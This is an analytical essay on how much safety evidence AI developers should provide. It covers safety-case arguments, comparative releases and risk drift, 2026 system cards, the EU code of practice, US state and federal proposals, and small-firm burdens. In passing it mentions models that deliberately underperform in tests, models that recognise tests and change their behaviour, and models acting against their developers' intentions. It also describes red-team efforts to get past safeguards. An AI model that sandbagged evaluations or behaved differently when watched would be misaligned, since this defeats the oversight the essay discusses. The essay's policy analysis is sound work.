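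An inability case has also become harder to keep short. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which was not the company's most capable model, reported that the model's internal workings appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effect on the model's behaviour was modest, but a careful reviewer would now want evidence on this point even for a less capable model.

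### After a model crosses a capability threshold

Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, as GPT-6.2 Astra is for attacks on company networks, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company could do this for an assistant that might help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The company wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year.

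Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and a paid "red team" tries to get the assistant to answer them. The company records how long each tester spends and how many useful answers they get. Banning the testers' accounts would slow the experiment down, so the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded total. To work out how much time to add, it has a separate team try to get around its identity checks.

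The company then estimates how many real attackers would put in that much time. Suppose 1,000 novices a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the assistant. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year. An unprotected assistant raises each novice's chance to 1 in 2,000, which gives 0.5 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards take 300 hours to get past and 2% of novices would persist that long, 20 people have the higher chance and 980 keep the lower one. The total is about 0.02 attacks a year, so the assistant adds about 0.01. If the safeguards took 100 hours to get past and 10% of novices persisted, the assistant would add about 0.05.

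The weak point in the calculation is the share of novices who would persist, because the company has to estimate it by surveying experts. Goemans and colleagues left a numerical risk threshold out of their template because they thought it would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. They are probably right about the absolute figure, but the calculation can still show whether risk is rising. This is useful because the company in the example keeps its red team working after release.

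The company also promises to correct a problem before risk exceeds the threshold. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real company would need. In the example above, a month without any working safeguards would add about 0.04 attacks, the same number as four years of normal operation. Evidence that the company can respond quickly may therefore be as important as evidence that its filters work.

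The table below lists some of the claims in the example case. The evidence column illustrates what a reviewer might ask for.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can add to this kind of risk only by helping novices in the way studied | Inability tests for other attackers and methods |
| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | A review by specialists who did not write them |
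| The testers are more capable than the average novice attacker | Their experience, pay and results on earlier systems |
| The assistant behaves the same way in tests and in real use | Checks for whether it recognises tests and changes its answers |
| The company will correct problems within a month | Records of how quickly it fixed earlier ones |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Company policy, and audits after release |

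The longer case still contains an inability argument, because the developer has to rule out the attackers and methods that its safeguard tests don't cover. But Clymer and colleagues say the numerical model may be unnecessary when the red team's results are clear, for example when getting past the safeguards takes more time than the assistant would save. They also describe variations that take less effort.

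The last two claims in the table are about the company more than the model. This supports the argument by Feakins and colleagues that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. They criticise the suggestion that evidence about organisations and training culture matters only for less capable systems. The example by Clymer and colleagues begins with a finished model, so a case that covered training decisions, such as whether to limit what the model learns about weapons, would probably be longer still.

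Besides safeguards, a safety case can rely on arguments that a model would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness arguments), or on the judgement of credible AI advisers (deference arguments). Goemans and colleagues note that an earlier paper by Clymer and others (2024) covers both.

### Arguing that a model is no riskier than an earlier one

A developer can avoid much of this work by arguing that its new model is no riskier than one already in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a comparative argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The developer chooses an existing system, explains why it is a fair comparison, tests both in the same way, and shows that any increase in risk stays within a stated tolerance. The EU code has a related provision for "similarly safe" models. This approach suits many minor releases, such as a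 faster version of a model that people have used for a year.

Lee and colleagues try the method on a government pilot in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for public contracts. No bid has a definitively correct score, so they compare how consistent the reviewers are with each other. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI. They conclude that pairing a human with the AI is no worse than using two humans.

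The trial is too small to show this convincingly. If the percentages count bids on which the reviewers disagreed, the difference is less than half a bid, and the AI arrangement's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Lee and colleagues also limited inconsistency to 5%. An arrangement with a rate of 4.9% would have met that limit despite being over 60% more inconsistent than the human reviewers, although it would have failed the direct comparison.

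A comparison also proves little if nobody has shown that the older system is safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often included no account of how well the baseline system had been assured. How significant a release looks can also depend on which model a reviewer compares it with. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI was not releasing a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks.

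The comparison should also cover how people will use the model. Suppose a new model is as likely as the old one to give dangerous help in any one conversation, but is cheaper and people use it five times as much. The new model could cause five times as much harm, even though the two would get the same score in tests.

### How small increases add up

Even if each comparison is careful, a developer that compares each release only with the one before can miss a large increase in risk over many releases. Suppose each release may be up to 5% riskier than the last. After 20 such releases, the latest model can be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times as risky as the original. If the original had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the latest could have a chance of about 1 in 38,000.

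| Increase allowed per release | Risk after 5 releases | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 times the original | 1.10 times | 1.22 times |
| 5% | 1.28 times | 1.63 times | 2.65 times |
| 10% | 1.61 times | 2.59 times | 6.73 times |

Twenty releases need not take long. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists seven cards that the company published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. At that rate it would reach 20 in about seven months. (The seven cover different kinds of product, including audio models, so they do not form a single chain of comparisons.)

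Risk can rise gradually from one model to the next even if the developer allows no increase, because small increases are hard to detect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 3% of test prompts and its successor does so for 3.15%, a relative increase of 5%. A developer would need to run roughly 160,000 prompts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A developer that runs 1,000 prompts will usually find no significant difference, and could keep finding none with each new model for years.

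The obvious remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that had a full safety case, and to limit the total increase. If the limit is 50% and each release adds 5% over the one before, the ninth release would exceed the limit and need a full case. If a full case takes 1,000 hours and a comparison takes 50, nine comparisons and one full case would take 1,450 hours, still far less than the 9,000 hours for nine full cases.

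The developer would have to keep the older model available and test it again each time it tests a new one. Testers get better at bringing out a model's abilities, so comparing a new score with one from two years ago could make the new model look more dangerous than it is, or hide that the old one was more dangerous than anyone realised.

### Three models compared

The following example applies these arguments to three imaginary models. It is an illustration, not a description of what any law requires.

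The first column describes a small model that reads planning applications for local councils and lists missing documents. Councils use it through an online interface to the developer's own servers. The second describes a mid-sized general chatbot that anyone can download. The third describes a frontier agent that can work on a computer for days without help. Tests show that, without safeguards, the agent could help a novice break into company networks.

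| | Planning model | Open-weight chatbot | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main claim** | It cannot cause serious harm, because it can output only items from a fixed list of 60 documents | Even without safeguards, it gives attackers little that they could not already download | Its safeguards keep the added risk below a stated threshold |
| **Supporting claims** | The interface blocks all other output, and council staff check the list before acting on it | It stays below every capability threshold after further training, with a margin for several years of better tools | The safeguards hold up against capable testers, the company can fix weaknesses quickly, and the agent does not take harmful actions on its own |
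| **Evidence** | A description of the interface, a day spent trying to get other output, and error rates on 500 old applications | Tests of versions with safeguards removed and with extra training in biology and hacking, and the same tests on leading open models | Months of red-teaming, trials with human volunteers, an estimate of added risk, tests of long unsupervised tasks, and records of training decisions and past repairs |
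| **Reviewers** | A colleague who did not build it, and a council that plans to use it | Outside specialists in biology and cybersecurity, before release | A separate internal team, outside testers with deep access, and a government body |
| **When to revise the case** | When the output or use changes | Before each new version, since nobody can recall the old one | Throughout its use, and whenever it gets new tools |

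The planning model's case is short because its developer limited the output to a fixed list, a safety measure that also makes the model much easier to assess. If the developer let council staff ask the model open-ended questions, the main claim would no longer hold. The developer would need capability tests, or at least the results of someone else's tests on the model it started from.

The chatbot is much less capable than the agent, but its developer has fewer arguments available. The example by Clymer and colleagues relies on account bans, filters and frequent repairs, and users who download a model can avoid all three. If tests showed that the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to change the model, keep it on its own servers or not release it, because a longer safety case would not solve the problem.

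The agent's safety case is the longest, partly because its developer has to keep working on it after the model is released. The case also has to cover what the agent might do without being asked, which is hardly a concern for the planning model.

### What developers published in 2026

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, are the closest public evidence of how much work developers do for different releases. They are not full safety cases, but Anthropic's show a clear difference between models that are its most capable so far and those that are not.

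Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that for models that do not "push the capability frontier", the company may skip work such as uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt tasks with and without a model's help, because it considers the results unlikely to change its view of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had described that model as not advancing the frontier.

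The table compares four of its releases. The figures for catastrophic risk cover weapons, automated AI research and models acting against their developers' intentions. They exclude cyberattacks, which have a separate chapter.

| Release in 2026 | More capable than Anthropic's earlier models? | Pages on catastrophic risk | Pages in the whole card | Biology tests involving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
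| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Yes | 42 | 319 | Yes |
| Sonnet 5, 30 June | No | 18 | About 145 | No |
| Opus 5, 24 July | No | 23 | About 193 | None listed |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Yes | 31 | About 210 | Yes |

The total of 319 pages comes from the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. Anthropic's transparency page shows that it has since released other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) dates to September.

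Page counts are a crude measure of effort because most of each card covers other subjects, such as benchmark performance. The tests are more informative. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran five automated biology evaluations and no trials with people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds biology evaluations that people carried out, and outside testing by AISI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It has about 17 pages on automated AI research, compared with three for Sonnet 5.

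This is fairly good evidence that one company adjusts its effort to a model's capability, but weaker evidence about low-risk models, because Sonnet 5 is not low-risk. As a precaution, Anthropic treats it as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applies safeguards to match. Even the shortest card in the table is far longer than a card for the planning model would have to be.

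Opus 5 shows how difficult the comparison can be. On automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, it did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area because of other evidence. Anthropic had already called its judgement that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold for helping to create new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models. Opus 5 therefore seems to have received lighter testing partly because it resembled a model that was close to the threshold.

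A comparison with Mythos 5 can also be too little evidence that a model is safe, because only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. A weaker model might still be more dangerous if anyone could use it without similar protections. As well as considering capability, Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as the publicly available Fable 5.

Anthropic's view of its earlier models can also change. In July, it rated the risk of Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions as "very low", partly by comparing it with Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for this kind of risk to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. When a developer revises its view of a baseline, it should also revisit the models it cleared by comparison. Anthropic could do this in its periodic risk reports, which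 cover all its models together, and this could help to limit drift.

Other companies' cards are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for known limitations, safety policies and evaluation methods. This saves repetition, but readers have to check whether the older material still applies. According to its *Frontier safety* page, the company publishes fuller results in separate reports, so a short card does not necessarily mean little testing. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

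The amount of testing can differ more between companies than between one company's major and minor releases. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what developers had reported about biological and chemical risks. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, including a trial with human participants, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but anyone could download R1, which is a reason for more testing before release.

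## How AI laws and codes sort models and developers

Anthropic decided for itself that Sonnet 5 needed less testing than Mythos 5. Laws and codes limit that freedom mainly by setting which developers have obligations. Governments broadly agree that developers of the most advanced models should publish safety frameworks, but CSIS found that they disagree about definitions and which developers to cover. The main rules base coverage on training compute, revenue or both, which officials can check without testing a model.

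### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as AI improves. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. That threshold stays the same until the European Commission changes it, so it can stop matching the standard.

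A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Both routes correct some mistakes, but a developer has to do some assurance work to make that argument, and the Commission can designate a small dangerous model only if it knows about the model.

Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must provide documents on transparency and copyright. Developers of models above it also have safety duties, which they can meet by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The list includes several small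 companies, but the safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

### What signatories can skip

Proportionality was a concern throughout the drafting. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) opened by noting that the drafters had been refining their approach to it. In the final version, signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This is close to the goal-based ideal, because a less advanced method is enough if it achieves that goal. But few such methods could conclusively rule out harm from a chatbot that can discuss any topic.

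Before releasing a model, signatories must identify and analyse its risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. They must always consider four risks, even if the model seems harmless: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Signatories have more choice about how deep their assessments go. They decide how many scenarios to develop and how much background research to do, as long as both suit the risk. During development, they can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose, and investigate further if the results are worrying. This is much like the two-stage screening that supporters of premise 3 have in mind.

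The code also lets signatories skip or reduce some specific duties:

| Duty | When a signatory can skip or reduce it | What the relief depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating earlier assessment work | The earlier work still suits the model's risks | What people already know |
| Protecting the model from theft | The model is weaker than one that anybody can download | Capability |
| Outside evaluation before release | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | Comparison, or the supply of evaluators |
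| Giving outside evaluators free access after release | The model is similarly safe or safer | Comparison |
| Updating the report on a leading model every six months | The model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it at the top within a month, or it is similarly safe or safer for every risk | Change, timing or comparison |
| Publishing a summary of the report | The summary is not needed to assess or reduce risk, or the model is similarly safe or safer | Usefulness or comparison |
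| Giving full detail in the report | The signatory is small or medium-sized | Company size |
| Having a board committee oversee risk | The signatory is small or medium-sized and gives the job to one board member | Company size |

Most of these concessions depend on the model, and the two that depend on company size affect paperwork and management more than testing. Small signatories can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but their size does not exempt them from it.

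The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator has little to do with risk. A developer qualifies if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could qualify more easily with a dangerous model than with a harmless one, because very few people can test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons.

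Some of the code's figures also act as rough minimums. Samwald and colleagues say that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. At that rate, a team that tested the four listed risks one after another would need 16 weeks. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These figures save developers some guesswork about how much work is enough, but they also set a minimum for low-risk models.

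The code also sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of incident. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines reflect more than severity, since a breach that hurts nobody must be reported sooner than a death, perhaps because a breach can spread.

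Graded deadlines are of little use if a developer is unsure whether it has to report at all. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems that OpenAI did not report, and says the unclear scope of the legal duty may be part of the reason.

### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an older one

The code gives its widest relief to models that are no riskier than a "safe reference model". This gives legal effect to the comparative arguments that developers use for minor releases. Developers compare the models separately for each risk, so a new model that is better at hacking but no better at biology might need outside evaluation only for hacking.

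The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer cannot reasonably foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

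The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

The reference model can qualify if the developer assessed it fully and sent the AI Office a report, or if it was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare a new model with an older one that nobody ever assessed to the code's standard. This matters less each year, because a new model that only matches one from early 2025 is now far behind the frontier.

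It is less clear whether a model that passed by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. A strict reading of the code would prevent this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full process, and a model that skipped parts of it arguably has not. The Commission could settle the question by confirming that reading.

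If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, but the developer must still update its report within a reasonable time if the case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened.

This relief is also much easier for established companies to use. A developer needs enough information about the reference model. Under the code, it is assumed to have this for its own models. It can rely on the same assumption for another developer's model only if it has everything needed to assess that model fully, including the parameters (the numbers that training produces). A start-up releasing its first covered model has no earlier model of its own to cite and probably knows too little about a rival's model. It may have to do more assurance work than a large company releasing an equally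 risky model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations are "frontier developers" under the act, and those with combined annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

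| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same, plus more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Publishes with each new model** | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any role outside evaluators played |
| **Publishes about the company** | No safety framework | A framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks |
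| **Reports to the state** | Critical safety incidents | Also summaries of the risks from using its models internally |

A company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million has to publish more about the same model, even though the model is no more dangerous. The compute threshold is just as abrupt, since a developer just below 10²⁶ doesn't have to produce any of these reports.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

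Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, although some differences remain, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. The main exception is that Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier developers. The other two states do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

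An audit increases assurance because someone other than the developer examines the work. But whether a frontier developer needs one depends on its revenue, so two companies could train equally dangerous models and only the one with more revenue would need an audit.

### The federal proposals and the dispute over 10²⁵

In October 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Because it is voluntary, it cannot force a developer to provide any particular amount of proof.

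The same month, Politico published a draft of binding legislation that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, a threshold one-tenth of California's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

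Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily. The leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so a model at the proposed threshold uses about 1% as much compute.

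Compute need not be the only test of which developers a law covers. A company spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) said the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). That framework covers a developer only if it exceeds 10²⁵ operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic argues that these thresholds apply the duties to developers whose models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks.

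Four imaginary developers show how much the second test matters:

| Developer | EU | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a chatbot trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Presumed to be covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A research company with no revenue, a $2 billion annual AI research budget and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to be covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
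| A large company with $5 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 10²⁷ | Presumed to be covered | All duties | Covered |
| A biology company with $20 million in revenue and a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If the bill keeps both tests, Sacks's objection is weak for most start-ups. A start-up that tripled its AI revenue every year from $20 million would pass $500 million in the third year, so the rules could "eventually" reach it, but by then it could probably afford a safety team. His objection is much stronger if the bill drops the revenue test. It also applies more to the EU's threshold than to Anthropic's framework, because the EU doesn't use revenue to decide who is covered.

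Anthropic has already raised its revenue threshold. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested about $100 million in annual revenue as one possible cut-off and recommended reviewing the thresholds periodically.

However, the money test protects start-ups regardless of what their models can do. None of the regimes covers the biology company in the table, even though its model might be more dangerous than the start-up's chatbot.

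### Compute

Training compute is easy to estimate before a model exists, so it is a useful first screen. But a developer could spend 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model that only generates video game scenery. A compute threshold would include that model, although a legal definition limited to general-purpose models might not. The same threshold would miss a protein-design model trained with a tenth as much compute.

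The Carnegie Endowment (2025) set out a similar criticism of SB 1047, that fixed compute thresholds may catch ordinary AI development while missing smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

Both errors get worse over time. As computing becomes cheaper, more developers can afford to train ordinary models above the threshold, and as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models can fall below it. Anthropic accepts in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

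Such a fall could quickly put a fixed threshold out of date. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the number needed falls threefold a year. A developer could reach the capability with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in a little over two years, or in about one year if the number fell tenfold a year.

Lawmakers cannot correct both errors by changing the threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ would spare more harmless models but miss more of the efficient, dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Annual reviews would keep the threshold from being years out of date, but they would not solve this problem.

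### Revenue

Revenue partly reflects a company's ability to pay for assurance and, to a lesser degree, how many people use its products, but it is a very poor measure of what a model can do. California's threshold counts a company's total revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained a large model to forecast grocery demand could count as a large developer if the model met the law's other criteria. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI.

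Failing to cover a rich company with nothing to sell is the more serious error. The research company in the table spends $2 billion a year, but California would not require it to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it. Neither test would cover a small group that removed the safeguards from a powerful open model, because doing so takes very little money.

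### Measured capability

Capability is a more direct measure of risk than compute or revenue, and the EU code bases much of its grading on it. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and explain in advance what safeguards each tier needs. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case tests miss some of the model's abilities or someone gets around the safeguards.

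The companies set these tiers themselves, though, so two signatories might put the same model in different tiers. A capability test could also overstate the risk of a model that answers difficult biology questions but gives little practical help with an attack. It could miss a model that deliberately underperforms, or one that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

Capability is also harder to use as a legal threshold. A legislature could write "dangerous capability" into a law, but developers would not know whether the law covered them until there were agreed tests for that capability.

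Even with good tests, someone would have to decide which models must be tested. Compute could still serve as the initial filter that Schuett and colleagues describe, but it would miss dangerous models below the threshold unless biology models and other specialised tools were screened separately.

### Form of release

None of these regimes uses the way a model is released as its main threshold. Such a threshold would work badly because it would cover a tiny weather-translation model that a university lets anyone download, but miss a model that can break into company networks and runs only on its developer's servers.

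A model's release method helps determine what a covered developer has to prove. Under the EU code, safeguards must suit that method, including in how well they resist attempts to remove them. The duty to protect a model from theft ends once its parameters are public. This is sensible, since people can then get the model without stealing it, but it lets a developer end one of its duties through an irreversible release. The developer must still show that the risk of an open release is acceptable, and for a very capable model that should be much harder than preventing theft.

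### How deep the proof has to be

The three state laws mainly define who is covered. They require large developers to publish a framework, but mostly let each company decide how many tests to run and how convincing the results must be. *Trust but Verify* still treats the level of detail in these frameworks as a choice for California to make as it implements the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That may be right, but a law can require companies to disclose how much testing they did without setting how much is enough.

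The leaked federal draft would require more checking without specifying how thorough it should be. Independent evaluators would periodically examine both developers and their models. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". If he is right, the thoroughness of the checks would depend more on the market for evaluators than on the model's risk.

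Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, partly because it includes standards or licensing for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress passed the draft unchanged, Illinois could lose its audit requirement. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

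The EU code comes much closer to matching the evidence it requires to the risk. A covered developer can run light tests first, reuse old work, compare a new model with an older one, and test its safeguards more thoroughly when more depends on them. But the required work still changes most at the compute threshold. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations normally needs no safety report, while one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ needs an assessment of at least four catastrophic or large-scale risks, even though the two may be almost equally capable.

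Above the threshold, much of the grading depends on the word "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer can therefore justify a short assessment of a weak model, but the definition sets no minimum number of tests or pages. The developer sends its report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or sometimes up to 15 business days later, so it may not learn that the assessment was too short until people are already using the model.

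## Whether small developers carry a lighter burden

A developer that doesn't know how much proof will be enough can pay a lawyer, do extra work to be safe, or guess. A company with ten employees can afford much less legal advice and extra work than OpenAI can. People who hope goal-based regulation would still be easier on small developers tend to conflate having few employees with having a low-risk model.

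A developer's size does not always match the risk of its model. Suppose four biologists at a tiny company adapt a downloadable model to redesign viruses for gene therapy, and the model might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Now suppose Google releases a harmless model that straightens crooked photographs. If assurance effort matched risk perfectly, the biologists would have months of work and Google would only have to write a page.

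*Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), a review for the British government, advised against making workplace safety law lighter for small businesses. Many of them work in dangerous trades such as construction, and earlier research had found small firms more prone to accidents than large ones. Löfstedt concluded that the law should reflect the level of risk instead. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, took the same view in its *Submission to the Löfstedt Review of Health and Safety Legislation* (2011), and warned that apparently low-risk workplaces, such as shops and schools, can contain serious hazards like asbestos. Small AI developers may differ from small builders because, although they have fewer people to notice a mistake, their models usually have fewer users who could be harmed by it.

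### Fixed and variable costs

Even a small developer whose model is low-risk may not get much relief, because only part of the cost of a safety case depends on risk. The fixed part includes learning how to write one, hiring or training someone who can, and finding out whether the law applies and what the regulator expects. This costs about the same for a model that identifies birds as for one that finds flaws in banking software. Proportionality lowers only the variable part, which includes testing, attempts to get past the safeguards, and outside review.

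Suppose the fixed part takes 500 hours a year, and the variable part takes 100 hours for each low-risk model and 3,000 for each high-risk one. Suppose also that a company with ten employees releases one model a year, a company with 1,000 employees releases ten of similar risk, and each employee works 1,800 hours a year.

| | Company of 10 | Company of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours per model, if low-risk** | 600 | 150 |
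| **Share of all staff time, if low-risk** | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| **Hours per model, if high-risk** | 3,500 | 3,050 |
| **Share of all staff time, if high-risk** | 19% | 1.7% |

The small company does only 15% more work than the large one on each high-risk model, but four times as much on each low-risk model. The fixed part is 14% of its work on a high-risk model and 83% on a low-risk one. Even if Premise 2 is correct and a lower-risk model needs far less evidence, the small company would still be at its greatest disadvantage with low-risk models.

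These numbers are invented. A company of 1,000 would probably spend more than 500 hours on the fixed part, because it has more people to train and more departments to consult. But it would have to spend 50,000 hours for the fixed part to take up the same share of its employees' time as at the small company.

Uncertainty can also raise the variable part. If the small company can't tell whether the regulator will want 100 hours of testing or 300, it may do 300 to avoid a rejection. A company that submits ten cases a year will soon learn what the regulator accepts.

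### Arguing a case or following a rule

Buhl and colleagues divide the extra cost of safety cases into risk management and documentation, which involves keeping records and organising them into an argument. Companies that already manage risk to a high standard, such as frontier developers that have kept their public promises on safety, can expect to pay mainly for documentation. A start-up that has never done a formal risk assessment would have to pay for both.

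They think showing compliance with rules is often cheaper for the developer than making a safety case, and gives it more legal certainty. They base this on writing about safety cases and regulation in other industries, not on measurements of what AI developers spend. They consider the higher cost of safety cases easier to justify when the law covers only a few well-funded developers. That is a reasonable defence of safety cases for OpenAI and Google, but it counts against extending them to hundreds of small companies.

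Having few developers to regulate also lets the regulator review each case more promptly and thoroughly. If a regulator had enough staff to review 50 cases a year and 500 small developers each submitted one, it would have to keep some waiting for years or approve most cases after barely reading them. A long wait would hurt a company with a single product more than a company with ten.

Complying with a badly written rule can still take more work than making a safety case. If the company of ten needs 50 hours to learn a rule, the rule takes less work than its 600-hour safety case as long as the required tests take less than 550 hours. A rule that required 1,000 hours of biology testing from a company whose model identifies birds would be a much heavier burden than a safety case. Goals can therefore mean less work for a small developer than bad rules, but not necessarily less than good ones.

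### Small firms under British goal-based rules

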